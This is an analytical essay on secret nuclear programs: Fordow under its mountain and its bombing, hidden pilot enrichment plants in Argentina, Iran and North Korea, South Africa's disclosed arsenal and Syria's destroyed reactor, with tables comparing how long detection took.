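Fordow's main halls lie an estimated 80 to 90 meters underground. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, judged in a study published three months before the strike that no Israeli bomb could reach them. Even the largest American penetrating bomb, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, goes down only about 60 meters, and the institute thought several would have to hit the same point to have a good chance of reaching the halls. Israel bombed other Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025 but was unwilling or unable to damage Fordow.

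On 22 June 2025 the United States dropped 12 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. The bombs fell through the ventilation shafts and exploded inside the plant, according to an assessment by Albright's institute cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025). A buried plant still needs air, power and entrances, as a buried data center would. Satellite images had shown excavation in 2009 for what experts took to be a ventilation shaft, which Iran later camouflaged, too late to keep the location secret.

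Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said four days after the strike that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working. In September 2025 the IAEA expected that the plant had suffered "very significant damage". President Trump had claimed that the strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. The IAEA's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because its inspectors have not been inside Fordow since the attack and have had to judge the damage from satellite images and what is known about the bombs and the centrifuges.

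Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reviewed images from November 2025 in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Iran had built roads to the two bombed shafts, briefly put up a crane, and then filled the holes with soil. The tunnel entrances were also still full of soil. Iran would have to rebuild the ventilation system before it could use the plant again.

### Fordow in the fighting of 2026

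On 27 February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported activity at Fordow and Natanz whose purpose the agency could not confirm without access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. The agency's June report describes new damage to entrance buildings at Natanz but does not list Fordow among the sites hit that year.

Attacks near Fordow seem to have mainly targeted air defenses and a research center, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The tunnel entrances were still under debris in mid-May, and by June Iran had placed new obstacles on the roads to them. An analysis by Albright's institute, reported by The Jerusalem Post, found little new damage to any enrichment site. The attackers had concentrated on places connected with building the weapon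 itself.

Iran does not appear to be repairing the plant. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of reconstruction at any of the bombed nuclear sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). On 18 November he said the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. A few days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

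The uranium is now a greater concern than the plant. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped them enriching, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock probably survived. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, another nuclear site in central Iran.

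### What did the mountain buy?

The mountain did less for secrecy than its depth suggests. It hid the centrifuge halls, but satellites could see the excavation, the entrances and the support buildings from early on. Outsiders had no reason to connect these with uranium, and a military base gave Iran an ordinary explanation for tunnels, guards and closed roads. This cover kept the plant from the public for about seven years, counting from the earliest images, or about three years after work resumed. Iran installed no centrifuges in that time, so secrecy preserved its option to enrich uranium there but yielded no enriched uranium.

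The mountain helped Fordow survive for almost 16 years after its exposure, through repeated Israeli threats and more than a week of Israeli bombing. Only the United States had a weapon that could reach the plant, the GBU-57. It used 12 of them on Fordow and two on the buried hall at Natanz, which has much less cover. Fordow's depth also gave Iran bargaining power in 2015, because the negotiators could not count on Israel destroying the plant if talks failed.

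Putting Fordow under a mountain made it hard to destroy but fairly easy to shut down, because the plant depended on a few entrances and two air shafts. Before the American strike, Albright predicted that blocking the tunnels and cutting the electricity would stop Fordow for months. Seventeen months after the strike, Iran had shown no sign of restarting the plant.

Iran said it built Fordow under a mountain because of the threat of attack. Its later behavior supports that explanation, since it kept using and improving the plant after everyone knew where it was. Most of the cost of going so deep therefore belongs to protection, not to the concealment premium. The threat of attack does not explain why Iran left the plant off its declarations, because a declared plant would have been just as deep. Iran did that to keep the plant secret, and the main consequences were lost trust and having to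 rebuild a hall.

It is harder to say how much money burying Fordow added to its cost. The Federation of American Scientists called dispersing and hardening enrichment plants "costly" but gave no figure. The archive includes a draft order that would have moved the budget for the final enrichment work to the Defense Ministry, but the published summary of the analysis by Albright and colleagues gives no amount.

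### Iran's newer deep sites

Iran repeated part of the Fordow episode at Isfahan. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack began that morning and the visit never took place. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium enriched to 60%. Iran says only that the plant came under attack.

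The IAEA had noticed regular traffic at the entrance to those tunnels by early February 2026. Later that month, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reported that Iran had buried all three entrances. Soil over an entrance protects the contents from missiles and also makes it harder for inspectors to enter, so the images cannot show which purpose mattered more.

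The second site, called Pickaxe Mountain, is about 2 km from Natanz. Iran said in 2020 that it would hold a centrifuge assembly factory. Analysts estimate that parts of it are 80 to 100 meters below the surface, possibly deeper than Fordow, according to Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*. Inspectors have never been inside, and it was not hit in the attacks of June 2025. Because Iran announced the site's purpose and its location is known, it is better evidence than Fordow that Iran will build deep underground even when it doesn't expect a site to stay hidden.

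Construction there increased while Fordow stood idle. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026) found more activity in 2026 than in any earlier year. Bermudez's team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran has moved from digging to building inside the mountain, according to ABP Live's *Iran’s Nuclear Site Sees Construction Surge Days After Trump Strike Threat* (2026). The team could neither confirm nor rule out an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges there. Albright's institute has judged the halls large enough for an enrichment plant, but their size doesn't show what Iran has put in them.

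In November 2026 the same institute drew attention to another set of tunnels, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Outside analysts publicly identified the site less than a year after visible building began in December 2025, but they do not know what it is for. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said it could be a new missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Revolutionary Guard sites, but that it was too early to tell (Cook 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

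## Why have states built a secret pilot plant and then expanded openly?

Iran already knew how to enrich uranium when it resumed work on Fordow in 2006. Like Argentina and North Korea, it had also hidden an earlier stage, when its engineers were still learning whether they could. Each country later announced, or had to admit to, a larger plant that it said was for civilian use.

A pilot plant is easy to hide because it fits in an ordinary building and needs little power, few staff and few purchases. The government doesn't have to explain a failure if the plant doesn't work. Once it does work, other governments can still block shipments of equipment, but they can no longer keep the state from learning the method. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) argues that once a country can enrich uranium to 20%, enriching it further to weapon grade becomes "a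 political decision rather than a technical problem".

A full-sized plant is usually harder to hide but easier to justify publicly. A large power reactor's yearly fuel takes about 30 times as much separative work as the HEU for one bomb, so a plant that supplies even part of that fuel could support a small weapons program.

### India's civilian route

India got the plutonium for its 1974 test through civilian cooperation, so it did not need a hidden plant. Canada supplied a 40-megawatt research reactor called CIRUS, which started up near Bombay in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes but did not accept international inspection of the reactor. In the mid-1960s it opened a reprocessing plant at the same site and presented it as a step toward future power reactors. India had to hide only its decision to build an explosive device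 and the work of a small team of scientists and engineers.

India only partly hid its purpose. The United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 warned India that they would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of what they had supplied. India set off an explosion anyway and called it peaceful.

India's concealment premium before the test was close to zero, because the reactor and the reprocessing plant had real civilian uses and India could run both at full size. Most of the harm came after the test, when Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American export law, partly a reaction to the test, required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear work as a condition of supply. Later programs could not easily copy India, and Argentina was one of the first countries to lose its supplier under the new policy.

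### Argentina announced its plant

The Carter administration stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors in 1978 because Argentina refused safeguards on all its nuclear activities. That year the Argentine atomic energy commission decided to enrich its own uranium. According to the CIA's *Argentina* (1985), the work was done by INVAP, a company the commission owned jointly with a provincial government. INVAP experimented with gaseous diffusion and then built a small pilot plant in the Bariloche area, about 1,000 miles southwest of Buenos Aires. It bought equipment from several West European firms through dummy companies. After some early success, it began building a larger plant at Pilcaniyeu, 60 km from Bariloche.

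On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who headed the commission, announced that Argentina could enrich uranium. He said the larger plant would be finished in 1985 and would make 500 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year. The CIA calculated that this would take 15,000 to 20,000 SWU a year. By Iran Watch's figures, that capacity is enough for about five or six bombs a year. But Argentina would have had to extend the plant or run it differently to reach weapon grade.

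Argentina chose to announce the pilot plant. It had not signed the NPT, so it had no duty to declare the plant. Six days later it showed the plant to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, but did not put it under safeguards.

The CIA thought domestic politics influenced the timing. The military government was about to hand over power to Raúl Alfonsín, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons research and whose advisers wanted to give nuclear energy a lower priority. Nuclear officials apparently hoped that a success would protect their budget. The outgoing president, Reynaldo Bignone, told Brazil in advance by letter. He wrote that Argentina had developed the technology "without any external assistance", which is hard to reconcile with the purchases in Europe.

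Accounts differ on whether the announcement surprised Washington. The Washington Post (1983) reported that it surprised American intelligence agencies, and the CIA's memo of that December described it as sudden. TIME's *Argentina* reported that American experts had expected it for some time. According to the CIA's 1985 account, the "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu had been known since 1981. Perhaps analysts knew of the site and of Argentina's ambitions but had not connected the site with enrichment, much as the planners of the 1991 air war knew of Tarmiya but not what it was.

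The pilot plant had proved that the method worked, but not that Argentina could use it on a large scale. Openness did not help Argentina finish the larger plant sooner. By 1985 the exteriors of two large buildings were complete, but the CIA expected financial and technical problems to delay full operation until 1987 or 1988. The plant ran until 1989 and then stood idle for about two decades, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*.

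Argentina lost less help from foreign suppliers than it might have feared. The CIA had expected the announcement to rule out most cooperation with the United States and Canada, which both required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. But West Germany, which was building Argentina's third power reactor, had to require safeguards only on what it sold, and it was still building the reactor in 1985. That year Argentina and Brazil also agreed to give each other more access to their nuclear facilities, so the announcement did not set off the rivalry the CIA had feared.

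The CIA found no evidence that Argentina had begun a weapons program. Pilcaniyeu therefore shows how a state can acquire the option of making bomb material, a less demanding goal than making a bomb.

### Exiles exposed Natanz

Iran's pilot stage took place at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that was nominally a watch factory. Iranian engineers tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002, using designs and parts from the Khan network. Iran later told the IAEA that it had enriched uranium to at most 1.2%. The tests showed that the centrifuges could enrich uranium, but not that Iran could run thousands of them together.

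Iran began building the large plant at Natanz while it was still testing at Kalaye Electric. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the construction site and described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. Albright's institute published satellite images that December and concluded that the site was for centrifuges. When the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, he found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot hall meant for about 1,000. Much larger underground halls for the main plant were next to it.

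Exposure forced Iran to go public when it did. Iran still followed the original version of Code 3.1, so it could argue that its declaration was not yet due. Nobody can know whether it would have declared the plant on time.

Iran had no such defense for Kalaye Electric, because it should have reported any use of uranium there. It first told inspectors that it had used none, and it kept them from taking samples until August 2003. By then workers had renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had used uranium in tests there. The small plant damaged Iran's credibility more than the large one did, because the unreported tests were a clear breach of its safeguards agreement.

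The open stage started slowly. Iran suspended enrichment for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. It then expanded Natanz under inspection, in defiance of the UN Security Council. Hecker (2010) reported in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that by 2010 only about 4,000 of the machines at Natanz, roughly half, were working, with a total capacity of about 4,000 SWU a year. He estimated that Iran had needed about 20 years to get that far.

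Iran gained no foreign suppliers by operating openly, and it came under sanctions. But it could run a plant much too large to hide and build up a stock of low-enriched uranium, which later made Fordow far more dangerous. It also had an open program to bargain over. The 2015 deal limited enrichment at Natanz but let it continue, a concession Iran could hardly have obtained for a workshop it denied using.

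### North Korea showed Hecker a finished hall

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, on 12 November 2010. His hosts took him to a new enrichment hall and said it held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. If so, the hall had twice the capacity of Iran's working centrifuges with half as many machines. Hecker had expected a few small groups of centrifuges and called his first look through the window "stunning". He could not confirm that the hall was operating, because his hosts hurried him through and answered as few questions as possible.

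North Korean officials had denied doing any enrichment work during all six of Hecker's earlier trips. In September 2009 North Korea told the UN Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded, but few outsiders expected a plant of this size. The plant was in a building that Hecker had visited in February 2008, when it was a fuel fabrication workshop. North Korea said it began converting the building in April 2009, the month it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Nobody outside had noticed the plant, although it stood in the middle of a site that analysts regularly watched from above.

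North Korea said the plant would make fuel for a small power reactor it had started building nearby, and the plant was about the right size for that. Hecker calculated that each year it could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for the reactor or, if modified, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium. He considered the civilian explanation plausible but warned that North Korea might have a similar plant elsewhere for weapons.

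North Korea chose to reveal the hall and picked a visitor the American government would believe. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*, which draws on Hecker's later work, describes the visit as a way to showcase the program's relaunch. The visit brought no lasting agreement and no legal suppliers, but the country could then expand at Yongbyon without pretending that it had no enrichment program. By 2022 it had added two more halls. The table gives estimates from Lewis and Lair's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (2025), which are based on satellite images and official photographs.

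| Plant | Year completed | Centrifuges | Capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 15,744 |
| Yongbyon, hall shown in 2010 | 2010 | 1,968 | 7,872 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 10,496 |
| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 1,968 | 7,872 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 7,872 |

### Did North Korea hide its larger plant?

North Korea may have hidden its larger plant and shown its smaller one, the opposite of what a state should do if secrecy is most valuable at the pilot stage. On these estimates, the plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, had twice the capacity of the hall that Hecker saw and was seven years older.

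Researchers led by Jeffrey Lewis found the Kangson plant with the help of leaked intelligence, and The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) made it public. An image from April 2002 shows the plant under construction. It stood about a kilometer from a main expressway, behind a long wall, and its main building seems to have had no underground section. An American intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

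Even then, experts disagreed about whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. Lewis himself said in 2018 that he could not be certain, and 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that it was not. In September 2024, state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among centrifuges at an undisclosed location. Lewis matched features in the photographs to satellite images of Kangson, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA now lists Kangson as an enrichment plant.

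The early history of Kangson is less certain than the table suggests. Lewis and Lair estimated the number of centrifuges partly from the 2024 photographs, so North Korea may have had far fewer there in 2003. The evidence that the plant was running by then is that its roof had no snow on it, which indicates heat but not its source. Kangson may have begun as a pilot plant where engineers learned to run the centrifuges before North Korea built the hall at Yongbyon. That would help explain how North Korea finished the hall in about 19 months, and it would fit the usual pattern for the early years.

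It would not explain why North Korea kept Kangson secret afterwards. By 2024 the plant could make about 70 kg of HEU a year, and the government had still not disclosed its location. Secrecy therefore remained valuable well beyond the pilot stage. One reason may have been that North Korea could offer to freeze or dismantle Yongbyon in negotiations while continuing to enrich uranium elsewhere. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim offered to give up Yongbyon in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump said afterwards that the Americans had raised other sites and that the North Koreans seemed surprised the Americans knew about them. If North Korea had hoped to keep Kangson under such a deal, the plant's exposure before the summit spoiled the offer.

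North Korea could keep a large plant hidden partly because it has admitted no inspectors since 2009 and tightly controls travel and speech. It also helped that a centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory. By contrast, the CIA expected Argentina's diffusion plant to need about 9.5 megawatts of electricity, and the remote complex had two generating plants of its own. The claim that full-scale production is hard to hide therefore holds better for diffusion plants and reactors than for centrifuges.

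North Korea may have more hidden plants. The Diplomat reported in 2018 that American military intelligence had detected a third secret site, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong among the country's suspected enrichment sites. South Korea's unification minister claimed in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog* (2026). He may have counted several buildings at Yongbyon separately. If some full-sized plants are still secret, the pattern of secret pilot plants and open expansion partly reflects which plants outsiders have found.

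The evidence supports a narrower case for a secret pilot stage. All three states got through their first technical difficulties before foreign governments could stop them, at little extra cost. How long secrecy was worth keeping depended on whether outsiders could get in and whether the government wanted recognition, trade or a deal that required it to show something. All three began their larger plants in secret and revealed them only when construction was well advanced, so other governments had to negotiate over buildings that already existed.

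North Korea's latest plant became known much faster than Kangson. Workers began a new building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024, according to the think tank CSIS, and by June 2025 the IAEA had pointed out that it resembled Kangson. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Kim toured a new enrichment plant a year later, and that the IAEA concluded the photographs matched the Yongbyon building. Kim said the plant would help expand his nuclear forces, and did not claim that it would fuel a power reactor.

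Even with official photographs, experts disagree about the new plant's size by a factor of two. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,600 centrifuges, while Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* gives about 9,184. Both estimates assume 28 groups of centrifuges but differ on how many each group contains. If the higher estimate is right, North Korea's known plants could together make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

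## What do South Africa's success and Syria's failure add?

South Africa and Syria both tried to keep their nuclear weapons work secret. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them before disclosing them in 1993. Syria was still building a reactor suited to making plutonium when Israel bombed it in September 2007, and President Bashar al-Assad's government never admitted it was a reactor.

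### Valindaba: a public plant with a secret purpose

South Africa's enrichment work began in the 1960s in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. In 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant. A 1994 history from the Institute for Science and International Security reports that by then so many people and organizations were learning of the project that the government could no longer keep its existence secret. In 1970 the government announced the pilot plant, the Y-Plant at Valindaba near Pretoria, and said it was for commercial enrichment.

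Israel had hidden Dimona's purpose in much the same way, but it had to let American scientists in. South Africa refused to put the Y-Plant under safeguards and did not join the NPT until 1991.

The cover story was partly true. The plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town, which left less capacity for bomb material. Probably little of this lost output counts toward the concealment premium, because South Africa needed some of the fuel anyway after the United States stopped supplying the research reactor in 1975.

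Technical problems set the plant back more. Its first stages started in late 1974 and the full plant in March 1977, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999). In August 1979 a chemical reaction between the gases inside shut the plant down, and it delivered no more HEU until July 1981. Improvements had raised its potential to 20,000 SWU a year, but it never reached even its original design output of 10,000 to 15,000. It made about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80% in its lifetime, or roughly 33 kg a year from 1978 to 1989.

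### The Kalahari test site

By mid-1977, South African scientists had built a nuclear device but did not yet have the highly enriched uranium to put in it. They had also dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert, the deeper of them 385 meters. They planned a trial that August without the uranium, mainly to rehearse the logistics of a real test.

A Soviet satellite detected the site on 30 July 1977, and another passed over it a week later. The Soviet Union told the United States, and American intelligence quickly confirmed it. Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. The French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel its contract to build Koeberg. South Africa sealed the shafts and abandoned the site.

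Foreign governments were right about the site but probably wrong that a full nuclear test was imminent. The claim that the trial would have used no HEU comes from South African officials, who had reason to play down the trial, but the production dates support their claim. The Y-Plant delivered its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978 and did not have enough for a device until late 1979.

The sighting did not stop South Africa's program, but it weakens the claim that the program stayed secret. A 1983 American intelligence report, cited by Barletta and Ellington, already dated the formal start of the weapons program to 1973. From 1977 on, South Africa was mainly hiding details, such as how many weapons it had and where it made them.

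### What the weapons cost

Armscor, the state arms company, took over weapons production in 1979. It built a factory deep inside a site for testing military vehicles. The building looked plain, and the only outward clue to its importance was a large embankment that hid it from a nearby road. About 100 people worked in the program in the early 1980s, and only 20 of them built the devices. The staff had grown to 300 by 1989, and Barletta and Ellington put the peak at about 400. Even the lowest estimate for Iraq's program is several thousand people.

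The yearly budget was about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million rand by the end. If it rose steadily from 1981 to 1989, running costs came to roughly 135 to 160 million rand. That is $40 to $47 million at the 1994 exchange rate, though that rate is a poor guide to the money's value when South Africa spent it. A new laboratory complex and improvements to the factory cost another 36 million rand. These figures do not appear to include the Y-Plant, which probably cost far more, as plants that make bomb material usually do.

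Secrecy seems to have slowed South Africa's program more than it increased the program's cost. Only native-born citizens with no other nationality could get clearance, and security rules forced Armscor to make many items itself. Armscor produced its first device in April 1982 but did not complete one that met its own standards until August 1987. Secrecy explains only part of those five years, because Armscor's strict safety and reliability requirements also caused delay.

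A more advanced South African weapon would have required a large explosive test without HEU. Testing in the open would have caused contamination and risked detection. An Armscor official said an enclosed building for the test would have cost about 12 million rand, roughly half a year's budget, and thought this might be prohibitive. Armscor never carried out the test.

### The disclosure of 1993

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and stopped weapons production that November. Technicians took the weapons apart between July 1990 and September 1991, again in secret. Waldo Stumpf, the head of South Africa's atomic energy corporation, said the government feared that an earlier disclosure would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

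After joining the NPT, South Africa had to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work. But IAEA inspectors noticed a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal and suspected a past weapons program. Leaks to the press followed, and the African National Congress, which was about to share power, accused the government of hiding some of the material.

De Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993. According to the CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad "probably forced" him to do so. Officials destroyed the last documents on nuclear policy on the day of the speech, so historians depend heavily on what participants chose to tell them. The uranium accounts are a better check. The IAEA at first found an apparent discrepancy in them, but in September 1993 judged the declared amount consistent with what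 the plant could have made.

### How far did low ambition make secrecy affordable?

South African officials said they wanted a few weapons to reveal in a crisis, so that Western governments would come to the country's aid. Members of the African National Congress doubted the weapons were only for bluff. Either way, the plan called for only seven weapons, which a plant about a quarter larger than the one North Korea showed Hecker in 2010 could supply.

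A small arsenal is easier to hide because it needs few workers, one modest factory and few foreign purchases. But secrecy was not clearly the reason South Africa kept its arsenal small. President P. W. Botha confirmed the limit of seven weapons in 1985, when he saw that the program's cost could rise sharply. An open program with the same purpose and budget might have built no more weapons, so the low output should not be attributed to secrecy.

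Keeping the program small also did not help hide its two most conspicuous parts. South Africa announced its enrichment plant, and even a single underground test required shafts that a satellite could spot. The program's small size made only the weapons factory easy to hide. South Africa could keep the rest going because it had capable engineers, many of them trained in Europe and the United States, and no inspectors in its enrichment plant.

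### A reactor in a plain square building

Syria tried to hide a reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Satellite pictures taken shortly before the strike showed a large square building, a smaller one nearby and several vehicles, according to Al-Bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). A small structure less than a kilometer away, on the bank of the Euphrates, was probably a pumping station for cooling water.

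The site lacked some features an observer might expect, such as a dome like the one visible at Dimona and, according to Assad, air defenses. Excavations in 2026 uncovered cooling infrastructure, though Syria may have buried some of it only while clearing the site after the strike.

Syria also spread the work over several places. The IAEA linked three other locations to the reactor, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). One was for making fuel. The other two held construction materials in transit, and Syria had planned to reprocess spent fuel at one of them. Keeping depots far from the reactor may have made the site look less active, but large building projects often have such depots for ordinary reasons.

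All this suggests a considerable effort at disguise, but news reports of the IAEA's findings don't give the cost of the disguise or the reactor. A plain exterior probably added little to the reactor's price, while separate sites and extra transport would have added more. Most clearly, Syria gave up protection, because air defenses would have made the site look important, as they would have at Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian site.

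The disguise would also have become harder to maintain once the reactor was running and giving off heat.

### How Al Kibar was identified and destroyed

The public first learned of the site from the air strike. Israel had evidently identified the reactor by then, though it did not admit to the raid until 2018. In 2008, American officials publicly accused Syria of trying to build a secret reactor. The building's shape and dimensions closely matched those of a known North Korean reactor, and American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build it. Anyone who knew the North Korean reactor could recognize the design, though the plain exterior could fool people who did not know what to look for.

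Israel probably bombed the reactor to keep Syria from making plutonium for weapons. In *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, Davenport (2026) considers that the reactor's most likely purpose. Israel may have struck when it did because the reactor was nearly ready. Grossi of the IAEA said in September 2026 that it "was almost completed", according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026). Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material, and Israel had also struck Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started. This explanation of the timing is an inference.

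### What the IAEA concluded

Assad said the building was "related to the military" and denied any interest in nuclear work. Syria quickly cleared the rubble. It let IAEA inspectors visit the site in June 2008 and then refused to let them return (Taipei Times, 2010). In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found that Syria had breached its safeguards obligations.

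The investigation then made little progress until 2024, when Syria let inspectors take samples at three related locations. Samples from one location contained particles of processed natural uranium, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government granted inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025.

In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site, which the agency had not known of. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, which fits Grossi's view that the reactor was almost finished.

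The IAEA confirmed in its report of 1 September 2026 that Syria had been building a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor and had made the fuel domestically (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. Grossi called the design "very efficient" at producing material for weapons but added that "intentions cannot be judged". On 9 September the board voted unanimously to end the investigation (Associated Press, 2026, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*).

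Albright's institute said the findings did not show the full scope of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's role, and Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea further.

The fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the reactor was gone, and the IAEA learned of it only because a new government reported it. Storage was far easier to conceal than production because tonnes of uranium metal behind a wall need no cooling water, little power and few staff.

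### Two programs compared

| | South Africa | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| What the government hid | The weapons work, including the purpose of a known plant | The reactor and its fuel supply |
| Scale | About 400 kg of HEU, six weapons | One unfinished reactor, 73 tonnes of uranium metal |
| Outside help | Foreign training, parts and some uranium | A reactor built with North Korean help |
| Stage when foreign governments intervened | A device without HEU, 1977 | A reactor not yet running, 2007 |
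| Official confirmation | 1993, by its own president | 2026, by the IAEA |

Both countries depended on foreign help. South Africa developed its own enrichment method but bought parts abroad, often in breach of sanctions. De Klerk denied that South Africa had obtained nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, but the Institute for Science and International Security described a long secret collaboration with Israel, which supplied some of South Africa's small stock of tritium, a gas that can increase a weapon's yield. Syria apparently relied on North Korea for the reactor itself, which spared it years of development but gave it a building that outsiders could recognize.

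News reports of the IAEA's findings don't give a start date for work at Al Kibar, so it is better to compare the two programs by the stage they had reached than by years. Foreign governments intervened in both before either country had enough material for a bomb. South Africa went on to build six weapons and Syria built none, mainly because the two exposures had different consequences. Syria lost its reactor, which its program could not do without. South Africa lost two test shafts in the desert but kept its enrichment plant, the Y-Plant. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said that the Soviets had raised the idea of attacking the plant in 1976 and that the United States had rejected it. Nobody else has confirmed his account, but no attack came.

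## What gave the programs away, and how long did it take?

Israel had identified Syria's reactor by September 2007, but the IAEA did not confirm what it was until September 2026. Most secret programs went through a similar period, when outsiders suspected something but could not prove it. The table therefore separates the first known suspicion from confirmation, meaning an admission, an inspection or other conclusive evidence. The delays are differences between calendar years, so each may be off by almost a year.

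| Program | Secret work began | First known suspicion | Confirmation | Years to suspicion / confirmation | Main source | Progress by confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor | About 1958 | July 1960 | December 1960 | 2 / 2 | People, then photographs | Under construction |
| Israel, reprocessing plant | About 1958 | December 1960 | October 1986 | 2 / 28 | A former technician | Weapons for about 19 years |
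| Iraq, calutrons | January 1982 | May 1991 | July 1991 | 9 / 9 | A defector and inspectors, after a war | 8 production machines, a few grams of HEU |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995 | By October 2003 | December 2003 | Up to 8 / 8 | People in the supply network, then a seized cargo | Tests of single machines |
| Iran, Kalaye Electric and Natanz | 1999 | August 2002 | February 2003 | 3 / 4 | An exile group | Just over 100 centrifuges in a pilot hall |
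| Iran, Fordow | 2002 to 2004 | By September 2009 | September 2009 | Up to 7 / 5 to 7 | Foreign intelligence, then Iran's declaration | No centrifuges |
| Argentina, enrichment | 1978 | 1981, by the CIA's later claim | November 1983 | 3 / 5 | Voluntary disclosure | Pilot plant only |
| North Korea, first Yongbyon hall | April 2009 | None known | November 2010 | None / 1 | Voluntary disclosure | About 2,000 centrifuges installed |
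| North Korea, Kangson | By April 2002 | 2010 | September 2024 | 8 / 22 | Leaked intelligence and satellite images | About 70 kg of HEU a year |
| South Africa, weapons | 1973 | July 1977 | March 1993 | 4 / 20 | Satellite images, then the president's disclosure | Six weapons, already dismantled |
| Syria, reactor | Not established | By September 2007 | September 2026 | Unknown | Foreign intelligence, then inspectors | Nearly finished when bombed |

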